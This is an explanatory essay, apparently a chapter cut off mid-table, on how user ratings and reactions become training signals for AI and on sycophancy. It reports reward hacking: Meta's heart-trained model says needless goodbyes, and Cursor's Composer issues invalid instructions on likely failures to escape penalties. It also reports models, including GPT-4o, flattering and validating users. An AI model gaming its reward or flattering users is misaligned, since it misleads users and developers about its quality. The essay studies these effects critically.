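In medicine and teaching, ratings went wrong because the raters lacked information, but they can also go wrong when raters know how good the work was. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studied a large online marketplace where employers hire people for remote jobs such as programming and design. Employers have 14 days after a contract ends to rate the worker, and a worker can lose future jobs because of a bad rating. The average rating rose from 3.74 stars in early 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of contracts with a perfect 5 rose from 33 to 85 per cent.

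Star ratings might have risen because workers improved. To check, Filippas and colleagues trained a model to predict stars from the written comments of an early period, then applied it to later comments. The comments became more favourable, but not nearly as much as the stars, and the researchers estimated that inflation caused more than half of the rise over six years. In the published version (2022), they say more cautiously that "much of" the increase was inflation. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

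The platform also asked employers for a private score that workers and other employers wouldn't see. Among employers who privately said they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4 per cent publicly gave four stars or more. After ten months the platform began to publish the private scores, averaged in batches so that workers could rarely tell who had given which, and the scores immediately started to rise. Employers had little reason to fear an angry worker, so the most likely explanation is that they didn't want to damage anyone's prospects. As bad ratings become rarer, each one does more harm, which makes raters even more reluctant to give them.

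Inflated ratings can still be informative. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model of rating behaviour to eBay data and found that 25 transactions were enough to identify a seller's type correctly more than 95 per cent of the time. When nearly everyone gets full marks, a few lower ratings are very informative. But training on such ratings would waste many comparisons. If 85 per cent of a model's answers get a 5 and the training method compares eight attempts at the same task, all eight would get a 5 about 27 per cent of the time, and the model would learn nothing from those groups.

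People who depend on ratings can also influence who gives them and what raters think the ratings mean. Staff can tell customers that anything below a 5 counts as a failure, though Filippas and colleagues note that most people on Uber and Lyft already know this. Sellers can also cut their prices. The theoretical model in *Harvesting Ratings* implies that low-quality newcomers may do this to collect good ratings, because buyers rate value for money and later buyers can't tell whether a good rating reflects a low price or a good product.

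Staff can also try to keep unhappy customers away from the survey. On Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao, 35 per cent of the service chats that customers rated had a score of 1 or 2, according to Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*. If staff could withhold the survey from half of those customers, the share would fall to 21 per cent without anyone getting better service. In the US hospital survey, patients who answer late tend to be less positive, and those who answer by telephone tend to be more positive, so a hospital could raise its scores by telephoning patients and counting only the quickest replies. CMS limits this by setting common rules for all hospitals and adjusting the scores for how patients were contacted.

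### Satisfaction and resolution at Alibaba

Two randomised trials on Taobao measured both how customers rated a customer service chat and whether they came back with the same problem. Customers rate a chat when it ends, often before a promised refund or exchange has gone through. The return rate is only a rough measure of unresolved problems, since some people give up or complain elsewhere, but it doesn't depend on how pleasant the chat was.

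Ni and colleagues studied 5,940 fairly new human agents over four weeks in early 2024. A random half had access to an AI assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Access raised the average rating by 0.042 points from a baseline of 3.46. For agents who used the suggestions because they had access, going from never using them to always using them would raise the rating by an estimated 0.184 points. The share of customers who returned within three days, about 38 per cent, did not change measurably. Ni and colleagues attribute this to the company's rules, which fixed what agents could offer. The AI could make a chat quicker and smoother, but it couldn't authorise a refund the rules prohibited.

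The effect varied widely among agents. Access raised ratings by 0.81 points among the agents with the lowest ratings before the trial, again with no measurable change in returns. Among the agents with the highest ratings, it lowered ratings by 0.28 points and raised returns by 0.9 percentage points, apparently because they switched between chats more and answered more slowly. For this group, ratings did reflect a real decline in service.

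In August 2024 Alibaba tested an AI agent that talked to customers directly, with a human supervisor who could take over. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers 647 workers and about 680,000 chats, of which roughly 6 per cent were simple enough for the AI. In those chats ratings fell by 0.41 points, but the share of customers who returned within seven days didn't change significantly.

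Wang and colleagues then matched individual chats with similar ones that humans had handled. When the AI finished the job alone, chats were 65 per cent shorter and ratings were 0.86 points lower, again with no clear difference in returns. They attribute the lower ratings to the AI's style of communication. Matching is weaker evidence than random assignment, because the chats the AI could finish alone may have been easier in ways the data don't record. In another group, where the AI had frustrated the customer before a human took over, ratings fell by 0.93 points and returns rose by 6 percentage points. These customers were reacting to a real failure as well as to the AI's manner.

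Neither trial compared an AI trained on ratings with one trained on something else, so neither shows what an approval reward does. Human agents got much higher ratings than the AI but, judging by how many customers came back, didn't solve more of the simple problems. This suggests that training the AI on ratings would have rewarded it for a more agreeable manner, even if it resolved no more cases. Customers could benefit from that, but a company whose main problem was that 38 per cent of them had to come back would want a different improvement.

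### How far the comparison with AI goes

People respond to what they believe will raise their scores, so doctors could have prescribed more opioids because of a rumour that this improved survey results, even if the rumour was false. Reinforcement learning on the ratings themselves wouldn't favour opioids if they had no effect on ratings. But a reward model's predictions of what people like can be wrong, and training on those predictions would then produce a similar error.

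Rating inflation may be weaker for chatbots. Employers on the online marketplace gave generous ratings because a bad one would hurt the person being rated. Few chatbot users have that reason to be generous, so their ratings may be franker. Filippas and colleagues make a similar point about products on Amazon, where ratings are more spread out than in markets where people rate each other.

Professional norms are a larger difference. A doctor who refuses an unnecessary prescription may score a little lower on the survey, but her training, her colleagues' opinion and her licence also give her reasons to refuse. A bonus for satisfaction competes with these motives without removing them. A language model also has habits of honesty and care from human writing and earlier training, but reinforcement learning changes the model itself and can weaken those habits. The nearest human equivalent is selection.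 If universities promote the lecturers whom students like and let the others go, the faculty changes over many years, whereas a model can change in one round of training. Unlike a university, though, a developer can test the new model before release and go back to the old one.

Models also learn from far more raters than any person meets. The average agent in Ni and colleagues' trial received about 66 ratings in four weeks. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.6 points, which is plausible on a five-point scale, chance alone would shift that agent's average by about 0.2 points, nearly five times the 0.04-point effect of access to the AI assistant. No agent could have learned from their own ratings that a new phrase raised scores by 0.04 points. Across all 390,000 ratings in the trial, the chance variation falls below 0.01 points. A model trained on pooled ratings can therefore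 learn ways of pleasing people that are too slight for any one worker to notice, and then use them in every conversation.

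## How users' reactions become a training signal for AI

A chatbot's developer can collect reactions from millions of conversations, but only those that users leave and the product records. Some reactions are deliberate, such as tapping a thumb or heart icon, or voting for one of two answers. Others are by-products of use, such as accepting a suggested line of code, rewording a question or returning the next day. Developers can use either kind to change a model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. They can also use reactions to choose which of several finished models to release, which can favour an agreeable model even if nobody trained it on approval.

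### Who leaves feedback, and when

Users rarely tap a feedback button, but they often react in the messages they type. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) examined 109 real conversations message by message and found that more than half of users' later messages contained feedback on the previous answer. Most of it was negative, though often mild. For example, a request to label the y-axis of a plot counts as negative feedback because it implies that the plot wasn't quite what the user wanted.

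Users rarely praised the model, and some of their praise was for answers it should not have given. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones, and when the researchers read them, they found that users tended to praise the model for answering improper requests. On a site where people come to test models, many of the praised answers responded to attempts to get around the safety rules. In logs from a free chatbot service, however, the requests that led to praise were better written than average, so that praise may have been for good answers to demanding questions.

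A developer who wants to learn from typed reactions first has to find them, usually with another language model. Liu and colleagues had a small commercial model sort every message into praise, complaint or neither, and it got 55 per cent right. Training on the content of complaints then helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

*WildReward* (2026) collected 186,000 user reactions from chat logs and trained a reward model to predict how satisfied the user was, without needing pairs of answers to compare. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) doesn't use a reward model. In its example, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, gets something else, and complains. The model then reassesses how likely each word of its answer is, given the complaint. Training makes the words that now look less likely rarer and those that look more likely more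 common. The complaint can therefore affect each word differently, whereas a thumbs-down counts against the whole answer.

### Meta's heart reactions

Han and colleagues describe how users' taps on reaction buttons lead to changes in a model's weights. They wanted a signal that was plentiful, clearly positive and associated with user retention, so they compared hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down. When the share of thumbs-up in a user's first-day feedback was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 5 per cent higher. The same difference in the share of hearts was associated with 8 per cent higher odds, and in the share of thumbs-down with 7 per cent lower odds. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because of their slightly stronger association with retention. Retention therefore influenced what the model was rewarded for, although the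 model never received a reward for return visits.

They then trained a small version of Meta's Llama model to read up to ten turns of a conversation, plus the chatbot's latest answer, and estimate the probability that the user would give that answer a heart. Answers with a heart counted as 1 and the rest as 0. Users almost never press the heart button, so a 0 is weak evidence of an answer's quality.

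An annotator compares two answers to the same request, but users leave hearts across unrelated conversations, so a heart may be due to the answer, the topic or the user's mood. Han and colleagues tested how much this matters by randomly discarding one answer from each pair in a public dataset. A reward model trained on the remaining answers was only about 3 per cent less accurate. This is encouraging, but random discarding spreads good and bad labels evenly over all kinds of request, whereas hearts cluster in personal writing, recommendations and what the paper calls "AI bonding". Users also often leave them at the end of a conversation.

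The reward model predicted hearts well. Given one answer that had received a heart and one that hadn't, it scored the first higher 85 per cent of the time. Han and colleagues also tested it on ten earlier versions of the chatbot, and found a correlation of 0.95 between the average predicted score on 10,000 prompts and the change in hearts when real users had tried each version. The reward model was much worse at judging whether answers were good. It was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals because users seldom reward a refusal. Filtering the training data barely reduced this bias.

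The main experiment combined the heart score with two other rewards, for helpfulness and safety, both trained on annotators' judgements. The language model wrote four answers to each prompt, and training moved it towards the best one, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Helpfulness always had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. Hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, which is 0, 9 or 23 per cent of the total. Real users then sent each version at least a million prompts.

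| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Safety violations on test prompts | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The gains rest on small numbers of hearts. A million prompts usually bring in about 1,000 hearts, and the version with the highest weight got about 1,280. By the paper's calculation, the 28 per cent gain could be from 19 to 37 per cent, and the 9.7 per cent gain from 1 to 19 per cent. The uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person may send dozens.

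Han and colleagues report the losses in helpfulness as 4 and 16 per cent. Those percentages are hard to interpret because a preference model's scores have no natural zero, so adding 10 to every score would change the percentages but nothing else. The gaps between scores are more informative. If these scores are on the usual preference-model scale, a drop from 1.53 to 1.28 means that annotators would prefer the answer from the version without hearts roughly 56 per cent of the time, compared with about 52 per cent for the middle version. These losses are modest, though a company would normally consider a new model that lost 56–44 to its predecessor a step backwards.

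Han and colleagues attribute the loss of helpfulness to a limited amount of training, since training more for hearts leaves less for helpfulness. Tasks compete for effort in the same way in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. The loss didn't come from users preferring unhelpful answers, because helpful answers tended to score well on hearts too.

The tone changed most visibly. Answers became more cheerful and gained exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

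### Why the model learned to say goodbye

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, probably because people who are pleased with a conversation leave a heart as they go, when the chatbot's last message is a farewell. A satisfying conversation produces both the farewell and the heart, but the reward model had learned only that the two occur together. This is the causal form of Goodhart's law, because the language model could produce a farewell at any time, whether or not the conversation was satisfying.

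In one highly scored response, the model answered a user's hello by saying it had been nice chatting and wishing them a wonderful day. When another user typed gibberish several times, the version with the highest weight on hearts said goodbye after each message. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without hearts.

The farewells account for little of the gain, however. Even if each additional "bye" had doubled the chance of a heart, the rise from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent of messages would have produced only about 2 percentage points of the total 28 per cent increase in hearts. Most of the rest probably came from the warmer tone. A needless farewell is easy to count and nobody would defend it, but some users may want warmth in a conversation about their relationships, so it is harder to say how much of the 28 per cent was reward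 hacking.

The reward model's average predicted score rose by 18 and 33 per cent for the two versions trained on hearts, which is within the margin of error of the real gains. More accurate predictions of hearts would therefore not have solved the problem. A different approval signal might have produced the opposite behaviour, since rewarding the number of messages would have discouraged goodbyes.

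### Choosing which model to release

Companies usually have several candidate versions of a model before a release. In an A/B test, they give different versions to randomly chosen users and compare the reactions. A company that releases the version with the best reactions is doing best-of-N selection on whole models. OpenAI runs such tests on a small number of users after its other checks, and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

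The GPT‑4o update of April 2025 went through this process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. When users tried these, they preferred the answers of one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees.

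The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone disagreed, finding HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user in extravagant terms. OpenAI confirms that some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, mostly in tone and style. None of its release tests measured sycophancy, and their results were generally good. Despite the testers' unease, OpenAI released the update because users had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

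The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that the chatbot's flattery was absurd. When one jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours.

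Users in the A/B test liked a model that others rejected within two days, possibly because compliments become tiresome when repeated. OpenAI's first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much focus on short-term feedback, without enough attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Most users may also have continued to like the update, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the complaints as coming from OpenAI's most vocal users.

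OpenAI said that thumbs ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so using them as a reward encourages agreement. It also said that the changes in the update together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Meta's weights show how an added reward can weaken the others. A heart weight of 0.3 reduces the combined share of helpfulness and safety from 100 to 77 per cent of the total, even though neither weight has changed. OpenAI hasn't published its own weights. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams examining HH afterwards decided that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

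That conclusion is plausible, but the public evidence doesn't establish it, because the update combined several changes. It's also unclear how new the ratings reward was. In its detailed account, OpenAI described a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as "additional", but it had said a few days earlier that it already used these ratings to shape its models. The late-March version it restored was also sycophantic, according to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote that the last couple of updates had been too flattering. So at least some of the flattery predated the April update.

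The A/B test's role is better documented, because OpenAI says users' reactions decided the release. But neither OpenAI nor the newspaper compares HH with the rejected candidates, which may have flattered people just as much.

A/B tests often can't show which change caused a result. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) reports a test on Taobao's live-shopping service, with almost two million visitors, in which a new version of the AI presenter led people to open more product pages. The test compared two complete systems that differed in several ways, so it can't identify which difference mattered. A company may not need to know that to choose which version to release, but if the winning version has developed an unwanted behavior, the company won't know which change to undo.

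### Public votes between models

Some of the most influential A/B tests have been public. On Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, anyone can type a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. The site turns the votes into scores with the same formula that preference models use. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64 per cent of the decided votes between them. High scores are commercially valuable because companies advertise their positions.

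When Meta announced its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said that an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on LMArena (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Maverick that people could download was a different version. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental one was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena also changed its policies and published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder (2025) describes the experimental model's answers as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

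LMArena then tested the ordinary version of Maverick. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* cites a user's post that put it in 32nd place. According to heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the site didn't expressly forbid customised models, so Meta hadn't clearly broken a rule. The episode suggests that tuning a model for conversation can make it rank much higher when users vote. Meta hasn't disclosed how it did the tuning, so Maverick isn't evidence of what training on votes does.

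The same month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, showed that companies could test many versions on the site privately and publish only one. They counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before the Llama 4 release and 10 from Google between January and March. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

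The dispute that followed was mostly about luck, since the best of several noisy scores will tend to be too high. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the margins of error overlap. They do, and a company that can publish the better of two scores benefits from that noise. But with margins of about 21 points either way, picking the better of two identical copies would add only about 6 points on average.

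The paper's larger estimates come from a simulation and are inconsistent. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, while another gives about 50 points from 20. LMArena objects that the researchers chose the simulated spread of scores arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says this gain disappears as new votes come in.

Companies can also select among versions that really differ. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger model that had looked about equally good in internal tests. They scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between, though some of that gap may be noise as well. LMArena considers this kind of selection a benefit because it helps companies find their best models. Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first response avoided the question of cherry-picking and the incentive it creates.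 New votes remove luck from a version's score, but the version keeps any advantage it gets from features voters like, such as emoticons.

Votes and requests from the site can also become training data. Companies that supply their models directly receive every request sent to those models, and others can ask for a fifth of the data on their own models, including the votes. Some requests recur, and 7.3 per cent of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. Singh and colleagues trained three models that differed only in whether 0, 30 or 70 per cent of their training data came from the site. They compared each with a Llama model of similar size on 500 difficult requests from the site, with GPT‑4o as the judge. The model trained without site data won 23.5 per cent of the time, the 30 per cent model 42.7 per cent and the 70 per cent model 49.9 per cent. On MMLU, a test of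 general knowledge, the three scored 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 per cent respectively.

LMArena rightly points out that no humans voted in this experiment. The drop on MMLU is also small, and the model trained on the most data from the site did better than the one trained on less. So training on this data made models much better at the kind of request people send to the site and no better at general knowledge, but the results are not nearly enough to show that it made them worse.

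### Training on live feedback

Most chatbot companies have taken a long time to turn users' reactions into model updates. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT‑4o in its first year, each with its own round of training and testing. Companies with narrower products have shortened this cycle to a day or less.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, did so first with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, the simplified reward is 0.75 for a suggestion the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one they reject and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

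0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so it pays to make a suggestion only when the chance is above 25 per cent. Releasing a new version and collecting reactions to it took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. Together these figures imply that programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and had to dismiss far fewer.

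Cursor has since applied the idea to Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. Daily Dose of Data Science dates the announcement to March 2026. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that the company collects reactions to the current version, converts them into rewards, adjusts the weights, tests for any decline and releases the result, as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, edits stayed in the user's code 2.28 per cent more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent. The rewards came from much the same reactions, so the test shows that training achieved its aim but isn't an independent check on the code.

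Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. It has to issue instructions in a fixed format to read files or run commands, and Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid instruction. The model began to issue invalid instructions on tasks where it was likely to fail, since those examples never counted against it. Later it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The share of replies with edits fell until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

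Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder in live training than in a simulation, because real users trying to get something done will notice. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must make the model better. Their argument depends mostly on that condition. Both tricks exploited the way Cursor turned behaviour into points, and neither depended on fooling anyone. A programmer who hasn't noticed a bug will also leave the faulty edit in place, which counts as a success. Still, programmers can run the code and see whether it works, which makes their reactions better evidence than a rating given at the end of a chat.

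The shopping site Taobao uses a model to suggest searches on its home page. According to *AIGQ* (2026), Taobao updates the model every day from live reactions, rewarding it when people click on its suggestions. In a ten-day A/B test, daily updates increased clicks. In a thirty-day test of the whole system, orders rose by 10.31 per cent and the number of users returning within a week rose by 3.73 per cent. Orders are closer to what Taobao wants than clicks are, but they don't show whether shoppers were happy with what they bought.

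Fast cycles also give a model frequent chances to learn new ways to influence people, which it can't do while it trains against a fixed reward model. With a five-hour cycle, a phrase that pleases users in the morning can become more common by the evening, and the next users react to the changed model.

Errors can build up in the same way. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, had small language models work through tasks by day and trained them each night on the attempts that a separate judge accepted. The users were simulated, and the judge received their reactions but not the results. On shopping tasks, where users could tell whether they had got the right product, one version of the judge misclassified polite resignation as approval, and three of its five models collapsed after the first night. With a more careful version, four out of five models stayed close to models trained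 on the true results for two weeks, but they later declined.

On customer support tasks, the customers couldn't see whether the agent had done what they asked. The careful judge read their reactions correctly, but in 80 per cent of the attempts it accepted, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it.

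## Flattering the user

The usual explanation for sycophancy in language models has three steps. People prefer flattering answers, reward models learn that preference, and training with those reward models makes flattery more common. The evidence gets weaker with each step. Several large experiments show that people like flattery, but there is much less evidence that training on their approval produces it.

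### Why agreement pleases people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared advice from language models with advice from people. The Decoder describes one case in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was all right. The most popular human reply was that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT‑4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people like such replies because they value thinking of themselves as decent, and flattery supports that belief without requiring them to change anything.

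Agreement can also please someone who only wants good advice. Suppose a user is 80 per cent sure that she was right in an argument. She thinks her chatbot is equally likely to be a good adviser, which judges such cases correctly 90 per cent of the time, or a useless one, which is right half the time. A good adviser would agree with her 74 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) and a useless one 50 per cent. If the chatbot agrees, she should raise her estimate of the chance that it is a good adviser from 50 to 60 per cent. If it disagrees, she should lower that estimate to 34 per cent.

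Her reasoning is sound as long as the chatbot forms its own opinion. If it copies hers, its agreement is no evidence that she is right, but she may not notice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in a preprint that people described a flattering chatbot as objective or fair about as often as they did a critical one.

### How often models take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on 3,027 requests for advice that Reddit users or professional columnists had already answered. A language model classified each answer as endorsing what the user had done, not endorsing it, or taking no clear side. Of the human answers that took a side, 39 per cent endorsed the user's actions. Cheng and colleagues report that the models' rate was "48% higher". This appears to mean 48 percentage points higher, or about 87 per cent, because their chart labels each model with its difference from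 39. But models often avoided taking sides, so only about 885 of a typical model's 3,027 answers counted towards its rate.

The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose posts where the top comment said yes, and the models cleared the poster in 51 per cent of them. Choosing posts this way sets the human figure at 0, which exaggerates the gap, because individual readers disagree more than a top comment suggests. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, had 200 people judge similar posts. These readers cleared the poster 27 per cent of the time even when both the top comment and a language model had blamed the poster. Cheng and colleagues say their finding also holds when they use crowdworkers' judgements as the baseline.

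A third set contained 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The models endorsed the act in 47 per cent of the answers that took a side. All of these tests date from March to August 2025 and used models that companies have since replaced.

### Preferred to what?

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to find out how flattery affects people. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either sided with them or blamed them. In the third, they recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT‑4o. The flattering version endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial chatbots did. The table shows how flattery, compared with criticism, changed people's answers on scales from 1 to 7.

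| | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute (801 people) | Own dispute, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People who had read flattery also trusted the model more. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read flattery. An approval reward would therefore have favoured the replies that left people less willing to make amends.

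The critical chatbot was a harsh comparison, though. According to the preprint by Cheng and colleagues, it was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few people would like eight rounds of such criticism, so the participants' preference for the flattering version doesn't show that they would prefer it to a fair adviser. The critical chatbot may also have made people more contrite, which would explain some of the difference in willingness to apologise. In the published paper, Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison and explain that people often took neutral replies as agreement.

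In one study from *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 391 people discussed a personal situation with either a flattering AI or a neutral one that presented several perspectives without taking a side. They rated the flattering AI 0.73 standard deviations higher for validation and recognition of their strengths, and 0.54 higher for care and understanding. They rated the two about equally for practical advice and new perspectives.

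In another study, 500 people talked briefly with three unlabelled AIs, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and chose which they would most like to continue with. The flattering AI got 54.6 per cent of the choices, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it had understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that their choice had given the most useful advice. This suggests that people's feelings influenced their choice more than their judgment of which AI was competent.

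The researchers produced the neutral AI's replies by having a model write an answer and then remove any validating language. This could have removed some ordinary warmth too, so people may partly have been choosing warmth rather than agreement.

*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Hall and Hart, published in *Computers in Human Behavior* (2026), in which 438 people each discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their view, one that disputed it, or a popular model with its usual settings. People liked and enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked with the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. Longer replies are only weak evidence of better thinking, since people have more to say when they are defending their view. The popular model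 had much the same effects as the validating chatbot, so it may have been flattering people without being asked to.

### Whether the appeal wears off

The backlash against the April 2025 update to GPT‑4o might mean that people soon tire of compliments. To test this, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI had twelve conversations with it over three weeks, on topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

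People who talked with the flattering AI felt more understood from the start than people who talked with the neutral AI, and this feeling grew faster. They also kept rating the conversations as more helpful. The AI had no memory of earlier conversations, so these effects didn't come from it getting to know them over time. The study lasted only three weeks and paid participants a bonus for completing every session, so it can't show whether they would have continued by choice. But they showed no sign of getting bored with the flattery.

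Users can check a website agent's work before they rate it, but someone who has followed flattering advice about a friendship has nothing comparable to check. If the friend stops calling, the user may never find out that an apology would have helped. Asking the user to rate the advice three weeks later would therefore probably reward flattery as much as asking immediately.

The harm to users in the three-week study was small. People who had the flattering AI were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those who had the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent about as much time with other people. They were also nearly as inclined to seek advice from the AI as from friends and family. In a separate study of 1,099 people, discussing a conflict once with the flattering AI didn't lead people to blame the other person more than discussing it with the neutral AI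 did. This supports the suspicion that the critical chatbot accounted for some of the effect on apologies in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, although blaming someone is different from refusing to apologise.

Political opinions may be more susceptible. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes three experiments in which talking with flattering chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme. The evidence conflicts on the effect in the headline, because Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant rise in how people rated themselves against the average person.

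### What preference data reward

If people like flattery, their choices between answers should show it, and a reward model trained on those choices could learn to reward it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) was the first detailed attempt to test this. The researchers used 15,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset that Anthropic had collected from paid annotators. They had GPT‑4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic, and then fitted a statistical model to predict which answer the annotator had chosen.

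Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer was chosen, although no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen. The statistical model correctly predicted 71 per cent of choices it hadn't seen, about as many as a large preference model trained on the same data, so these features may capture much of what such a model learns.

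Researchers at Meta reached a more sceptical conclusion three years later. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that an assistant should agree with a user who is right. In three datasets, they had a language model grade how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim was valid. The last two columns of the table show, in percentage points, how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one.

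| Dataset | Who chose | Wins for the more agreeable answer, leaving out ties | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers judging as if they were the user | 59% | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors judging answers to their own requests | 59% | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 52% | +4.1 | −2.3 |

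Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and occurs mostly where agreement is appropriate. This fairly summarizes the three datasets together, but the Chatbot Arena results are the most relevant to rewards based on users' approval, because those voters judged answers to their own requests. In those results, agreement had its largest advantage when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. The measured advantage could be off by ten points or more if it is based on few comparisons (the paper's minimum is just over 100). The answers also usually came from different models, so the more agreeable answer may have won for other reasons.

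A preference for justified agreement can still lead a model to agree with users who are wrong. If most users in a dataset are right, a reward model may learn to score agreement highly whether or not the user is right. Meta's chatbot learned to say needless goodbyes in much the same way.

Sharma and colleagues found more direct evidence that a real preference model rewarded flattery. They used the preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 to pick the best of several answers, then repeated the selection after giving it a conversation in which the user explicitly asked for truthful answers. The second selection produced more truthful answers, so the preference model could identify truthful answers that it had not picked the first time.

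### When training amplifies flattery

A weak preference can have a strong effect on a model, depending on how hard training pushes. If r is the reward and β the weight on the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, the policy that maximises reward minus penalty gives each answer a new probability of

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

Suppose that answers are either flattering or frank, and that every flattering answer scores higher than every frank one by the same amount, Δ. Dividing one kind's probability by the other's gives

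new odds of flattery = old odds × e^(Δ/β)

A win rate of 59 per cent corresponds to a lead of ln(0.59/0.41) = 0.36 on the usual preference-model scale. If 10 per cent of the original model's answers are flattering, the results are:

| Weight on the penalty (β) | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14% |
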